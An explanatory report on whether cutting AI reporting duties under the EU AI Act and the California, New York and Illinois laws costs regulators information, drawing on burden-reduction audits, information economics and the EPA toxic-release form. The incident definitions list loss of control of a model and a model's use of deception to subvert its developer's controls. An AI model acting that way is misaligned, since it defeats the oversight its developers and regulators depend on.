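# Does cutting AI reporting burdens cost regulators the information they need?

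## What companies report, and the ways a reporting burden can be cut

A reporting duty is a legal or agreed obligation to give a public authority specified information, on a schedule or when a particular event occurs. Banks regularly report their loans and losses to their supervisors, factories declare the chemicals they release, and makers of medical devices notify the authorities when a device injures a patient. Developers of general-purpose AI models, which can do many kinds of tasks and go into many products, became subject to such duties only recently. The European Union's AI Act has applied to them since August 2025, and a California statute since January 2026. Laws in New York and Illinois will follow in January 2027.

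Every such duty imposes a burden, which is the time and money that those who must report spend on doing so. Governments have tried for decades to shrink that burden, often by a round percentage, and in 2026 the EU amended its AI Act with simplification as the stated aim. Few people object to dropping forms that no official reads, but cuts may also remove forms that officials do read, and an authority that stops receiving those may miss a danger it would otherwise have caught. Governments have cut enough reports in enough industries to show, at least partly, how often that happens.

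### Why regulators depend on what companies tell them

A food plant's managers see it every day, while an inspector sees it for a few hours a year, so the managers normally learn of a fault first. The gap is wider with AI because the developer holds the model, the test results and the logs, and outsiders have nothing to inspect when a company runs a model only for its own staff. According to *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026), California trusts companies to design their own safeguards and disclose the evidence because they hold much of the technical expertise, and its law gives public bodies the means to verify that evidence.

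The big AI developers were already publishing safety frameworks before the law required it. The California Legislature acknowledged this in *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), but made disclosure compulsory because it found that not all of them reported consistently or sufficiently. It also wanted to hear promptly about serious incidents, so that the state could respond while a risk was still emerging.

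When no law requires disclosure, the company decides what to report. The Reuters journalists Merken and Scarcella (2026) explain in *Do AI companies have to disclose dangerous incidents?* that the United States has no general federal requirement to report dangerous model behaviour. Some older rules written for other purposes still apply. A listed company must disclose a cybersecurity incident within four business days of judging it material to investors, and every state has a law on leaks of personal data. But a developer that sees something alarming in its own tests, with no breach and no injured customer, may have no clear obligation to disclose it.

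### Four parts of visibility

Visibility is what a regulator can see of a risk. It has four parts: coverage, detail, timeliness and checkability. A report can do well on one and badly on another.

Coverage is the share of relevant events or firms that appear in reports to the regulator. California's duties apply only to models trained using more than 10<sup>26</sup> computing operations, and the heavier duties apply only to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. By design, the reports leave out what happens at smaller firms, though the Legislature noted that models from smaller companies may one day pose catastrophic risks too.

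Laws that look alike can require very different amounts of detail. A California incident report must include four things: the date, the reasons the incident qualifies, "a short and plain statement" of what happened, and whether the company was using the model internally. The EU's Code of Practice, published in 2025, is a voluntary way for developers to show that they meet the AI Act. Developers that follow it must also supply a root-cause analysis, the chain of events, any patterns found in monitoring and the corrective measures taken, according to a summary by the AI evaluation organisation METR (2026). An official could count incidents from the Californian reports, but would need something closer to the European ones to work out why incidents keep happening.

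Timeliness depends on both the length of the deadline and when it starts to run. California allows 15 days from discovery of the incident. The New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026) sets a deadline of 72 hours, which can start once the developer has enough facts to reasonably believe that an incident has occurred. A company that spends three weeks working out whether it has seen an incident would therefore find New York's rule harder to meet than the shorter deadline alone suggests.

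The last part, checkability, is whether the regulator can test a report against other evidence. Illinois goes furthest among the American states. Under the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, a large developer must hire an independent auditor every year and give that auditor its unredacted documents, though the state receives a redacted copy. METR points out that the auditor checks whether the developer followed its own published framework and the Act's requirements, not whether its models are safe. The law firm Latham & Watkins, in *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026), expects few suitable auditors at first, because financial auditors may lack AI expertise and AI safety researchers may lack experience of formal audits.

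Regulators also see information that the public doesn't. All three states exempt incident reports from their public-records laws. New York's office will publish nothing from them until 2028 at the earliest, and then only anonymised totals in an annual report to the governor and legislative leaders. Illinois starts a similar report in 2029. Developers must separately publish certain documents on their own websites. A government could cut either the incident reports or the website documents without changing the other, so "less transparency" is too vague to describe a particular reform.

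### Seven kinds of cut

Politicians tend to announce a cut in reporting burdens as a percentage of hours or money. That percentage doesn't show what officials did to the reports, and they can reduce the burden in at least seven ways.

1. Raise a threshold, the line below which a company need report nothing. A carmaker stops reporting collisions that caused less than $1,000 of damage.
2. Shorten the form. A factory that used to state how much of a chemical it released now certifies only that the amount stayed under a limit.
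3. Ask for reports less often, or later. A bank that filed every quarter files every half-year.
4. Replace single reports with summaries. A manufacturer sends one quarterly table covering 300 pump failures in place of 300 separate accounts.
5. Remove duplicates. New York's office may let a developer meet its incident rule by following an equivalent federal one, provided that the state gets a copy of each report.
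6. Turn submission into an on-request duty. An AI developer in Europe fills in a standard form about its model, keeps it on file and hands it over when the regulator asks.
7. Make the duty voluntary. California encourages developers to report incidents involving models below its computing threshold, but does not require it.

The last three examples come from new AI laws, whose drafters chose the lighter option from the start. Withdrawing a reporting duty and never imposing it have much the same effect on what the regulator knows about the risk.

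These cuts affect what regulators can see in different ways. Raising a reporting threshold removes whole events, and so does making a duty voluntary, though companies then choose which events to leave out. A shorter form keeps the event but drops details. Summary reporting can keep the full count of events while omitting the circumstances an official would need to check any one case. Under an on-request duty, companies still hold the full information, but someone at the regulator has to know when to ask for it. Removing a true duplicate loses no information as long as the second authority can get the first one's copy.

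The size of a cut may not show how much useful information regulators lose. Deleting thirty of the forty boxes on a form may be harmless if officials only ever used the other ten. Even a small rise in a reporting threshold could remove most of the reports if most events fall just above the old one.

Real reforms combine different kinds of cut. An earlier Californian bill, which the governor vetoed in 2024, would have required incident reports within 72 hours and an independent audit every year. The Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53* shows that the enacted law extended the deadline to 15 days, required less in transparency reports and frameworks, and dropped the requirement to disclose testing. The redraft made at least two kinds of cut, and removing the audit also made the reports harder to check. New York has since adopted a 72-hour deadline, and Illinois has adopted both a 72-hour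 deadline and an audit requirement.

### How governments count the burden

Most European programmes for cutting paperwork rest on the Standard Cost Model, a method that Dutch officials developed and other governments copied. The arithmetic is simple:

burden per year = hours per report × hourly labour cost × number of reports per year

The number of reports filed each year is the number of firms multiplied by how often each one files. If 10,000 firms each file a quarterly form that takes two hours, at £25 an hour, the work takes 80,000 hours and costs £2 million a year. Filing the same form annually would cut the cost by £1.5 million, to £500,000.

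The calculated saving is £1.5 million whether the regulator used the quarterly forms to spot failing firms in time to act or never read them, because the formula has no term for what anyone learned from them.

The British version is deliberately narrow. One edition of the UK government's *Technical Annex* on burden reduction calculates the labour cost from official wage statistics, adds an uplift for non-wage costs and multiplies by estimates of the number of businesses. A later edition, *Technical annex*, counts only direct costs, such as time spent filling in forms, and excludes "second order effects" such as changes in behaviour. This is defensible as accounting if the government wants to know what its forms cost, since second-order effects are hard to estimate. The total becomes misleading when someone uses it to judge whether a form was worth having.

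*The Administrative Burdens Reduction Programme, 2008* (2008), a review by the National Audit Office, which scrutinises British public spending for Parliament, gives the example of landlords, who must have gas boilers serviced. The programme counted the time a landlord takes to submit the form certifying the check, but not the cost of the servicing. The certificate may be the only way an authority learns that a check took place, but counting it separately makes it look like pure overhead that could be cut without weakening the protection.

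The Standard Cost Model also gives odd results for AI. The European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) listed 21 companies that had signed the whole Code, only a few of which build models advanced enough to fall under its safety chapter. If 20 developers each spent 1,000 hours a year on reports, at £100 an hour, the total would be £2 million. The entire British baseline in 2005 was just under £20 billion, about ten thousand times as much. By this measure, reporting by the leading AI developers is a very small burden, so a case for cutting it has to rest on other grounds, such as delayed releases, the demands on scarce specialists or the risk that secrets leak. The Commission does maintain that signing the Code reduces a company's administrative burden compared with proving compliance another way.

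The US Paperwork Reduction Act, which Congress passed in 1980 and rewrote in 1995, requires a federal agency to get approval from the White House budget office before it asks ten or more people or firms the same questions. The agency must estimate the burden in hours, invite public comment and renew the approval at least every three years. It must also show that the information has "practical utility". The Act defines this as the agency's ability to use the information, particularly to process it in a timely and useful fashion, so a form that the agency has no staff to read should not be approved.

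That is, at least in outline, a test of value, which the Standard Cost Model lacks. But while the American procedure counts burden in hours, which officials can add up across the whole government and compare from year to year, it judges utility only with a yes or a no. Nobody has measured the utility, so nobody can subtract lost utility from saved hours. The Act also governs only federal agencies, so it doesn't cover the state AI laws.

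### What the reviews of burden reduction measured

If the budgeting method leaves out the value of information, auditors might still have assessed it. Britain's programme is a good place to check because it was large and the National Audit Office examined it more than once. In 2005 the government set out to cut the administrative burden of regulation on businesses and charities by 25 per cent by 2010. By December 2007, 19 departments and public bodies had reported some 150 completed measures, worth about £800 million a year, or 6 per cent of the baseline.

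The auditors were sceptical of the claimed savings because the original estimates came from small samples, departments calculated their savings in different ways, and there was little independent validation. In the four departments the auditors studied most closely, about 78 per cent of the savings claimed in 2007 came from initiatives that began before the programme. Businesses had hardly noticed any savings. When asked about the past year, 1 per cent of them said compliance had become less time-consuming and 40 per cent said it had become more so.

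All of this concerns the cost of reporting and who felt it. The 2008 review covered the reductions that departments claimed, the benefits for business and the management of the programme. None of these parts counted the information that departments stopped receiving. The review took as given that the programme did not seek to change the protections that regulation offered, but that aim does not show whether the protections stayed the same. The auditors recommended better validation of the larger savings, with business representatives involved. They could also have recommended involving the inspectors who used the forms.

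Many of the measures could not have deprived anyone of information. One of the best known let 1.2 million companies send information to shareholders by email instead of post. The shareholders got the same information, and the companies saved on paper and postage. A programme made up entirely of such changes would deserve its praise. But a total in pounds combines these savings with those from any cuts that did remove information, and a reader cannot separate the two from the total.

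Earlier and later British reviews covered the same issues. The National Audit Office's *Reducing the cost of complying with regulations* (2007) found that the programme was not certain to meet its objectives, and recommended filling gaps concerning productivity and the experience of businesses. The government's final account, *Simplification plans 2005-2010*, put the net saving at more than £3.5 billion a year. A later scheme aimed to save £10 billion over one parliament, but the National Audit Office's *The Business Impact Target* criticised it for not relieving businesses where they felt the burden most.

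In 2018 the European Court of Auditors examined how the European Commission reviews existing laws, including through its simplification programme, REFIT, and found the programme's rationale unclear. In a more relevant audit in 2005, the US Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, examined twelve collections of information under the Paperwork Reduction Act. It found that officials had certified them as meeting the Act's standards even though the supporting evidence was often missing or partial, which casts doubt on how seriously agencies took the practical utility test. Neither audit was designed to measure what regulators lost when a report ended, so that evidence has to come from particular industries.

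### What AI developers must report now

The AI duties fall into three groups: reporting incidents, reporting evaluations and risk assessments, and documenting the model itself. In the EU, developers must document their general-purpose models unless the models are free and open-source and pose no systemic risk. The Act uses "systemic risk" to mean large-scale risk specific to the most capable models. Incident and risk reports are required only for models with systemic risk, generally those trained with more than 10<sup>25</sup> operations. Developers that decline to sign the Code, as Meta did, must show by other adequate means that they comply.

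The three American states share a trigger for incident reports, the "critical safety incident". It covers four things:

- unauthorised access to a model's weights (the numerical parameters that training sets), or tampering with or theft of them, that results in death or injury;
- harm from a catastrophic risk, meaning one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or destroy more than $1 billion of property in a single incident;
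- loss of control of a model that causes death or injury;
- a model's use of deception to subvert its developer's controls, outside a test designed to elicit this, in a way that materially raises catastrophic risk.

The European entries below follow METR and the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025). The start dates for New York and Illinois come from two legal briefings, *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026) and *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026).

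| | Incidents | Evaluations and risk assessments | Model documentation | Status, December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **EU** (under the Code) | To the AI Office, the Commission's AI supervisor, within 2 to 15 days of a serious incident, depending on the harm | Model Report to the AI Office before the model goes on the market | Developer keeps the Model Documentation Form and sends it to the AI Office on request | Duties apply since August 2, 2025; Commission can enforce since August 2, 2026; models released before August 2025 have until August 2, 2027 |
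| **California** | To the Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovery* | Large developers publish summaries with each new model, and send the Office summaries of risks from internal use every three months† | Developer publishes basic facts (release date, languages, intended uses, restrictions) with each new model | In force since January 1, 2026 |
| **New York** | To a new office in the Department of Financial Services within 72 hours* | As in California, with internal-use summaries to the new office† | As in California | Starts January 1, 2027 |
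| **Illinois** | To the state emergency management agency and the Attorney General within 72 hours* | As in California, with internal-use summaries to the agency†; redacted annual audit report to the agency and the Attorney General | As in California | Starts January 1, 2027; safety framework and audit from January 1, 2028 |

\* Within 24 hours, to an appropriate authority such as the police, if the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury.
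† Or on another reasonable schedule; New York and Illinois must agree to it.

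## Theory: when fewer reports tell a regulator less, and when they tell it more

Decision theory values a report by how much it improves someone's decisions, which gives a way to measure what a regulator loses without it. By that measure, extra reports can never hurt a regulator who could read them without spending time or effort. The case for cutting reports rests mostly on the facts that officials spend hours reading them and that companies change what they send when the rules change.

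### When reading is free

The basic result comes from the statistician David Blackwell, who began proving it in 1951 and completed the proofs in *Equivalent Comparisons of Experiments* (1953). He called one source of information about an unknown more informative than another if a decision-maker could use it to get every result the other made possible, whatever the decision. QuantEcon's teaching notes, *Blackwell's Theorem on Comparing Experiments*, give the equivalent statistical test, which is whether someone could generate the less informative signal by adding randomness to the more informative one.

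Cut-down reports usually meet this test. An official with 300 separate accounts of pump failures can compile the quarterly table from them, but nobody can rebuild the accounts from the table. The official could then ignore the accounts and decide exactly as someone with only the table would, so having the accounts can't make the decisions worse. The same is true of a long form compared with a short one, or reports of all incidents compared with reports of only the serious ones.

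Under the theorem, cutting reports can't leave a reader better informed if reading takes no time or effort, but it can leave them equally well informed. A report that would never change anyone's decision adds nothing, and neither does a second copy of a report, so many cuts may be harmless. The theorem also can't rank every swap a government might make. A short quarterly form and a long annual one each contain something the other lacks, and the better choice depends on whether officials need to act fast or understand causes.

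### Crying wolf

Blackwell's comparison also takes the content of the reports as given. In *A Theory of "Crying Wolf"* (Takáts 2006), the people filing them respond to penalties. A bank handles a payment that may be money laundering. It can pay to monitor the payment, which gives it an imperfect warning sign, and can then pay to file a report. The government sees whether the bank filed, but not how worried the bank was, and decides how hard to investigate. It fines the bank if it prosecutes a payment that the bank didn't report, but never for reporting an innocent customer.

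As a made-up example, suppose one payment in ten is laundering and the warning sign is right nine times in ten. A bank that files only when the sign points to laundering reports 18 per cent of payments. Half of those are laundering, compared with 1.2 per cent of the payments it doesn't report, so its reports are very useful for sorting payments by risk. If the bank files on every payment, a reported payment has a 10 per cent chance of being laundering, which the government already knew.

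The bank starts filing on clean-looking payments when

chance of laundering × chance the government finds out × fine > cost of filing

That happens once the fine passes about $41,000, if the chance of laundering is 1.2 per cent, the chance of discovery is 20 per cent and filing costs $100. In the full model, very low fines give the bank no reason to monitor. Moderate fines can make it report only suspicious payments. High fines make it report every payment, and prosecutions fall back to their level with no reports, although the bank is now paying to monitor and file. Takáts calls this the "Information Laffer curve", after the curve on which tax revenue rises and then falls as the tax rate goes up.

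Takáts wrote in the version published in 2011 that "more reports can mean less information", which is consistent with Blackwell. Anyone could turn a selective set of reports into an indiscriminate one by filing a report on every payment, so the larger set is less informative.

In the model, a reform that keeps the duty to report and the fines but makes each report quicker to file, with an online form or software that drafts the text, could overwhelm the regulator with defensive reports. The cost of filing stops the bank from reporting everything, so Takáts suggests charging banks a fee per report, perhaps returning the money to the industry as a whole. With the numbers above, a fine can produce selective reporting only if monitoring costs no more than 7.2 times as much as filing. Halving the cost of filing also halves the most that monitoring can cost, to 3.6 times the old filing cost.

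FinCEN, the American agency that receives banks' reports of suspicious transactions, raised its fines for failures to file from $0.1 million in 2002 to $35 million in 2004. The number of reports banks filed each year grew by about 20,000 a year in the late 1990s and by about 45,000 a year after 2001. Prosecutions for money laundering peaked in 1999 and then declined. FinCEN complained that banks were filing to protect themselves, whether or not they were suspicious.

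This evidence is suggestive, but it comes from one country over a few years that included the September 11 attacks. The prosecution figures also count only cases in which laundering was the most serious offence, so they leave out cases where a report helped convict someone of a worse crime. Takáts offers his policy ideas as suggestions for debate, which seems right.

*The impact of anti money laundering oversight on banks' suspicious transaction reporting* (Gara, Manaresi and colleagues, 2019) compared the reports Italian banks filed before and after on-site inspections. Inspected banks filed more, especially when the authority followed up with some kind of intervention, and the increase wasn't confined to low-quality reports. This is consistent with Takáts's model, in which pressure improves reporting until it becomes excessive. So a rising number of reports doesn't by itself show that banks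 are crying wolf. Economists still worry about excessive reporting, which dalla Pellegrina, Di Maio and colleagues describe as a crucial shortcoming that any system against money laundering has to address.

The model should apply less well to the leading AI developers, because there are few of them and a European incident report with a root-cause analysis gives a regulator far more information than the mere fact that a company filed. It would apply better to a rule under which thousands of companies using AI had to file a one-line notice and were fined only if they didn't.

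### More reports than officials can read

In Takáts's model, the government can't tell reports filed out of concern from those filed defensively. In practice, a regulator may be able to tell them apart easily but run out of time to read them all.

Suppose a regulator gets 1,000 reports a year, 20 of which reveal a real defect. Its staff can examine 200, chosen at random, so they expect to find 4 defects. The government then raises the reporting threshold, and 700 of the reports stop arriving. If those 700 would have revealed 4 of the defects, the remaining 300 reveal 16. Staff can still examine 200, so they expect to find two-thirds of the 16, or about 10.7, more than twice as many as before. If the 700 would have revealed 14 defects, the remaining reports reveal only 6, and staff expect to find 4, the same as before.

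The answer changes with the number of reports that staff can examine. The table gives the defects they should expect to find.

| Reports staff can examine | No cut | 700 reports removed, holding 4 defects | 700 reports removed, holding 14 defects |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 4 | 10.7 | 4 |
| 500 | 10 | 16 | 6 |
| 800 | 16 | 16 | 6 |
| 1,000 | 20 | 16 | 6 |

If staff can't examine all the reports that remain after a cut, the cut helps them find more defects if it removes a smaller share of the defects than of the reports. If they can examine all the remaining reports, the cut helps only if those reports contain a larger share of the original defects than the share of the original reports that staff used to examine. Staff who already examine every report gain nothing from a cut and miss every defect in the reports it removes. The number of filings officials open is therefore better evidence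 about a proposed cut than the hours it would save companies.

Automated triage moves a regulator down the table. Suppose a program ranks all 1,000 reports and staff examine the top 200. If that group contains 18 of the 20 defects, a cut that removes 4 defects must do harm, because staff can then find at most 16. If the program ranks poorly, staff are closer to picking at random, and the cut may still help them. As software gets better at reading reports, having too many becomes a weaker reason to stop collecting them. Deleting boxes from a form also does more harm, because a program can rank reports only by what is in them.

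Even without software, the regulator may not need a cut in reporting. If each report states how severe the event was, staff can set aside the 700 minor ones, examine 200 of the other 300 and find the same 10.7 defects. They can still go back to a minor report if it later turns out to matter. A cut leaves the regulator better informed only if staff can't easily sort the reports themselves, as in Takáts's model, where the government never learns how suspicious the bank was. Otherwise the cut benefits the companies and whoever pays to store the reports, which may be a good enough reason to make it.

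The example leaves out patterns that appear only across many minor reports. Suppose 40 of the 700 mention the same valve, which leaked a little each time and hurt nobody. None of the 40 reveals a defect by itself. Staff picking 200 reports at random from the full 1,000 would read about 8 of them, perhaps enough for someone to wonder about the valve, but after the cut they would see none. Thresholds based on harm are especially likely to cause this loss because they remove near misses, events that could have caused reportable harm but did not. The example can also overstate a loss, because if five reports reveal the same defect, the regulator can do without four of them.

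### How people respond to a threshold

So far we have assumed that moving the reporting threshold doesn't change the events themselves. But people who know where the threshold is may change what they do.

American banks must report any cash transaction above $10,000, and Takáts describes how launderers respond by splitting large deposits into smaller ones. Someone with $57,000 can avoid a report by making six deposits of $9,500. If the government raised the threshold to $20,000, three deposits of $19,000 would be enough. The government would lose reports of ordinary transactions between $10,000 and $20,000, and evasion would take half the effort.

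In 1996 the United States added a requirement that banks report anything they find suspicious, such as a run of deposits just under $10,000. The authorities deliberately left "suspicious" vague so that launderers couldn't plan around it. But a bank that doesn't know what counts, and can be fined for guessing wrong, has a strong incentive to report too much. A clearer rule would reduce this over-reporting but make evasion easier, and moving the threshold wouldn't remove that tradeoff.

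In the banking case, the customer evades a report that the bank must file. Evasion is easier when the company that must report an event also measures it. The company can lower a repair estimate from $1,050 to $980, record one long outage as two short ones, or delay deciding whether it has had an incident. Such behaviour should produce unusually many recorded events just below the reporting threshold and few just above it. A death is much harder to reclassify than a repair bill, but with a threshold set at death, the regulator learns of the danger only after someone has died.

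### Whether companies will volunteer the rest

A government that makes reporting voluntary may hope that companies will keep doing it, and economic theory gives that hope some support. Grossman, in *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality* (1981), and Milgrom, in *Good News and Bad News* (1981), developed the argument that economists now call unravelling. They wrote about sellers and buyers, though Milgrom thought similar models could describe regulatory decisions.

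Suppose five companies had 0, 1, 2, 3 and 4 serious incidents last year, and the regulator knows the spread but not which company had which. If all five stay silent, it treats each one as average, with 2 incidents. The company with none would rather prove it, so it discloses its count. The average among the silent four is then 2.5, so the company with 1 incident discloses its count too. This continues until only the company with 4 incidents is silent, and the regulator can infer each company's count without having required any reports.

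Dranove and Jin (2010), in *Quality Disclosure and Certification*, list eight assumptions behind this argument, including that disclosure costs nothing, that companies know their own quality and that readers draw the right conclusion from silence. If disclosure is costly, only companies above some level of quality disclose. If some companies have never looked for problems, a company that found some can stay silent and appear not to have looked. Readers may also be too trusting. In an experiment by Jin, Luca and Martin (2021), reported in *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?*, senders disclosed good information and withheld bad, and many receivers weren't sceptical enough about the silence unless they got repeated feedback. Regulators rarely get feedback about incidents that nobody reported.

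Milgrom's proof also assumes that the reader can check a statement such as "I have reported everything I know", which comes close to assuming that the problem doesn't exist. In a variation where the reader can absorb only a limited number of facts, the sender reports the most favourable ones. An overloaded regulator that relies on voluntary reports is therefore worse off than the one picking 200 at random, because the companies choose what it sees.

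Dranove and Jin describe models in which a duty to disclose leads companies to gather less information. For example, a drug company that must publish every finding on side effects might run fewer studies of them. This is one of the better theoretical arguments for removing a disclosure duty, because the regulator could end up knowing more. The argument is much weaker if the law also requires companies to run the tests.

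Unravelling works because a good company gains by standing out from the bad ones. A more basic reason to doubt that it will help regulators is that they may use what one company reveals to write rules for all of them. *Seeking Truth for Power* (Coglianese, Zeckhauser and Parson, 2004) starts from this point and treats an industry's silence as something its members have to maintain together.

In the paper's example, two companies each get a payoff of 10 if both stay silent. A company that talks alone gets 8 and leaves the other with nothing, and if both talk, they get 6 each. Neither gains by talking alone, so both stay silent. But if one company could meet stricter rules cheaply and would get 11 by talking alone, it would talk whatever its rival did. The rival, expecting this, would do better to talk too.

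Something like this happened in the 1970s, when makers of aerosol sprays opposed a ban on CFCs, the propellants that damage the ozone layer. S.C. Johnson, which had developed water-based propellants twenty years earlier, revealed that a ban was feasible when it announced that it would stop using CFCs. Others in the industry may retaliate against a company that does this. A former retail executive told Coglianese and colleagues that after his company cooperated with regulators, there was "trash talking" by industry leaders, and competitors tried to hold up its construction projects.

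Companies that volunteer information are therefore likely to be those with least to lose. Compulsory reporting corrects for that in principle, but Coglianese and colleagues note that a missing report is easy to spot and an incomplete one is not. When the US Environmental Protection Agency offered an amnesty to companies that had failed to submit studies of toxic substances, they handed over 11,000 old studies. Some companies said the rules had been unclear and denied concealing anything. The agency had still been receiving much less than the rules required, so anyone measuring the effect of a cut should use what companies actually sent as the baseline.

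### Reports that arrive and reports that officials must request

An on-request duty can reduce overload, because officials read only the records they ask for. But they can lose information if asking takes time and effort or if they don't know what they need. Agencies "must know what to ask for", as Coglianese and colleagues put it, and a company answering a demand seldom adds anything beyond what the demand covers. The company can also contest the demand and delay its answer for a long time.

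The US Food and Drug Administration's investigation of tobacco in the 1990s shows how hard it can be for a regulator to know what to ask. Its laboratories ran tests hundreds of times to establish whether manufacturers were adding nicotine to cigarettes, but learned nothing useful. Better leads came from people inside the industry and from patent applications in which tobacco companies boasted of ways to control nicotine levels. The companies had filed those applications with a different agency for their own reasons.

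In 2003 a whistleblower told New York's attorney general about improper trading in mutual funds. Because of that tip, the federal securities regulator knew which records to order from the funds. A duty to provide records on request works much better when regulators also receive information they didn't ask for, such as tips or incident reports. The American vehicle regulator depends on requests that follow up on such information. Two cuts made together can therefore reduce what a regulator learns by more than the sum of their separate effects. If a government raises the threshold for incident reports and also requires documentation only on request, officials receive fewer of the reports that would have prompted them to request it.

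The duty also works better for standing documents than for incidents. A regulator knows that every AI model on the market should have a documentation file, so it could ask for ten at random, but it can't ask for the details of an incident it hasn't heard of. It could ask every company each quarter whether anything has gone wrong, but that would amount to a reporting duty.

### What each kind of cut should do

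These arguments lead to a prediction for each of the seven kinds of cut.

| Cut | Prediction |
|---|---|
| Raise a threshold | Officials find fewer problems if they, or their software, could already examine most reports. They find more only if they were overloaded, couldn't sort the reports themselves and the lost reports held few of the problems. Events cluster just below the new line. |
| Shorten the form | Officials hear of the same events but misjudge more of them, unless they can work out the deleted details from what remains. |
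| Report less often, or later | Warnings arrive later. This does damage where a problem can grow serious between one report and the next. |
| Replace single reports with summaries | Officials still see trends in the totals, but miss faults that the table's categories don't separate. |
| Remove duplicates | Officials lose nothing if the second authority gets the first one's copy promptly and in full. |
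| Move to an on-request duty | Officials ask when another source alerts them and seldom otherwise, so the loss grows if the government cuts those sources too. |
| Make the duty voluntary | Reporting falls most among companies with the worst records, and the industry looks safer than it is. |

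## Audit evidence: the shorter toxic-release form in the United States, 2006 to 2009

In December 2006 the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) allowed more plants to replace a detailed annual report on a toxic chemical with a short certificate. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), Congress's auditor, then worked out how much detail officials and the public could lose. Because the rule mainly shortened a form, in theory officials would still have heard about the same chemicals at the same plants but would have misjudged more of them.

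### The long form and the short one

Congress created the reporting requirement behind the Toxics Release Inventory in 1986, two years after a leak at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. According to GAO's *Toxic Chemical Releases* (2007), the company ran a similar plant in West Virginia, which had 28 or more leaks of that chemical.

Plants in listed industries must report if they have at least ten full-time employees and make, process or use more than a set amount of a listed chemical. For most chemicals the amount is 25,000 pounds a year (about 11 tonnes) for making or processing and 10,000 pounds for other uses. In 2006 the list covered 581 chemicals and 30 chemical categories. Plants send the reports to EPA and their state, and anyone can search them online by chemical, county or zip code.

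A plant files a separate Form R for each chemical. The plant reports how much of the chemical went into the air, water and land, how it arrived at those figures, and how much it recycled, treated, burned for energy or sent elsewhere. It also reports accidental releases, the previous year's totals, forecasts for the next two years and any steps it took to cut waste.

On Form A, the short form, a plant identifies itself and the chemical and certifies that the amounts stayed under a limit, so readers get a range instead of a number. EPA's database uses the midpoint of that range as its estimate, 250 pounds under the old limit and 1,000 under the new one. A plant that released 100 pounds every year and always filed Form A would seem to have quadrupled its releases in 2006. EPA's Science Advisory Board warned that the change would make the data hard to compare over time and between plants.

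When GAO surveyed the inventory's coordinators in the 50 states and the District of Columbia, 41 reported using its data for some kind of enforcement work, and 17 used it to choose plants for other environmental inspections. Ohio compared the reports with plants' permits to look for violations. The federal tax authority used them to find companies that might owe a tax on ozone-depleting chemicals. Form A would still help the tax authority, because it names the chemical, but it would be much less useful to an inspector looking for a plant whose releases had jumped.

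### The December 2006 rule

EPA's *Toxics Release Inventory Burden Reduction Final Rule* (2006) raised the short form's limit on the total amount of a chemical that a plant handled as waste, including what it recycled or treated, from 500 to 5,000 pounds. The plant could release no more than 2,000 pounds of that total. People usually describe the rule as raising the limit from 500 to 2,000 pounds, which is right only for releases.

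The rule set stricter conditions for chemicals that persist in the environment and build up in the body, such as lead and mercury. Plants could use the short form for these chemicals for the first time, but only if they released none and handled no more than 500 pounds as waste. They still had to report dioxins on the long form. The rule also tightened eligibility in one way, by counting accidental releases towards the general limit, which EPA expected to disqualify about 95 forms.

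EPA's working group had dropped the option of a higher general limit early on because of the information the inventory would lose. According to internal documents that GAO read, the White House budget office preferred this option and wanted to raise the limit tenfold. Senior managers restored the option, but the EPA offices that relied on the data reviewed a draft without it. The economic analysis EPA published with the proposal did not estimate the value of the lost information. EPA received more than 100,000 comments, most of them hostile, and added the 2,000-pound cap on releases in response.

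### What GAO counted

GAO applied the new limits to the Form Rs that plants had filed for 2005, the latest available. It also interviewed EPA officials and read the agency's records of how it wrote the rule.

The audit found that plants could replace about 22,200 Form Rs with the shorter Form A. Some 3,565 plants could replace all of their Form Rs and stop reporting amounts entirely. One of them, a petroleum storage terminal in Los Angeles County, had released less than 2,000 pounds each of 13 chemicals, including benzene, into the air. People in more than 1,700 counties could lose detailed information on at least one chemical, and people in 64 counties could lose it on every chemical.

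GAO compared the 22,200 forms with two totals. In its summary, it used all of the nearly 90,000 reports that plants filed for 2005, which makes the loss about a quarter. In the main text, it used only the 79,000 or so Form Rs, which makes the loss 28 per cent. The second figure is the better measure of lost detail, because the other reports, nearly 11,000 of them, were already Form As and had no detail to lose.

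Even 28 per cent overstates the share of forms that the 2006 rule made eligible for the short form. GAO explained in a footnote that about 10,500 of the 22,200 forms had already qualified under the old limit, but the plants had sent the long form anyway. The rule made about 11,700 more forms eligible, or 15 per cent of the Form Rs. GAO included the other 10,500 because plants that must file the long form for some chemicals are less likely to use the short one for the rest, so a plant that could now use the short form for more of its chemicals might also switch those that already qualified.

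EPA had counted 11,861 newly eligible forms in the 2004 filings, which was close to GAO's count, but the two agencies disagreed about how to measure the loss of information.

### How under 1 per cent and over a quarter can both be right

EPA calculated that if facilities switched to the shorter form for every newly eligible report, the inventory would lose the details of 5.7 million pounds of releases, or 0.14 per cent of the national total. GAO did not dispute the figure, but argued that it hid the effect on particular places.

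The cap on releases almost guaranteed that the newly eligible forms would account for only a small percentage of the national total. The average Form R for 2005 reported about 57,000 pounds of releases, because a few very large plants raise the average. The newly eligible forms for ordinary chemicals averaged about 600 pounds. Even if each had reported the maximum of 2,000 pounds, together they would have accounted for less than half a per cent of the national total. EPA could have calculated this without examining any community, so the percentage is very little help in judging what a community would lose.

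Suppose a mine near one town releases a million pounds a year, and ten workshops in another town release 1,000 pounds each. If the workshops all switch to the short form, the country loses the details of about 1 per cent of its releases, but the second town loses all its figures. According to GAO's analysis, 64 counties could lose all their figures this way.

Adding up pounds also treats all chemicals as equally dangerous. EPA has a screening model that weighs each release by the chemical's toxicity, how people might be exposed to it and how many people live nearby. Louisville, Kentucky, used the model's scores to decide which chemicals to investigate. E.H. Pechan & Associates' *Review and Analysis of the Effect of EPA’s Toxics Release Inventory (TRI)* (2007) recalculated the city's scores without the forms that could switch to the short form under EPA's original 2005 proposal, which had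 no separate cap on releases. The score for cobalt fell from 66,201 to 1,588. About a third of that fall came from forms that already qualified for the short form under the old limit.

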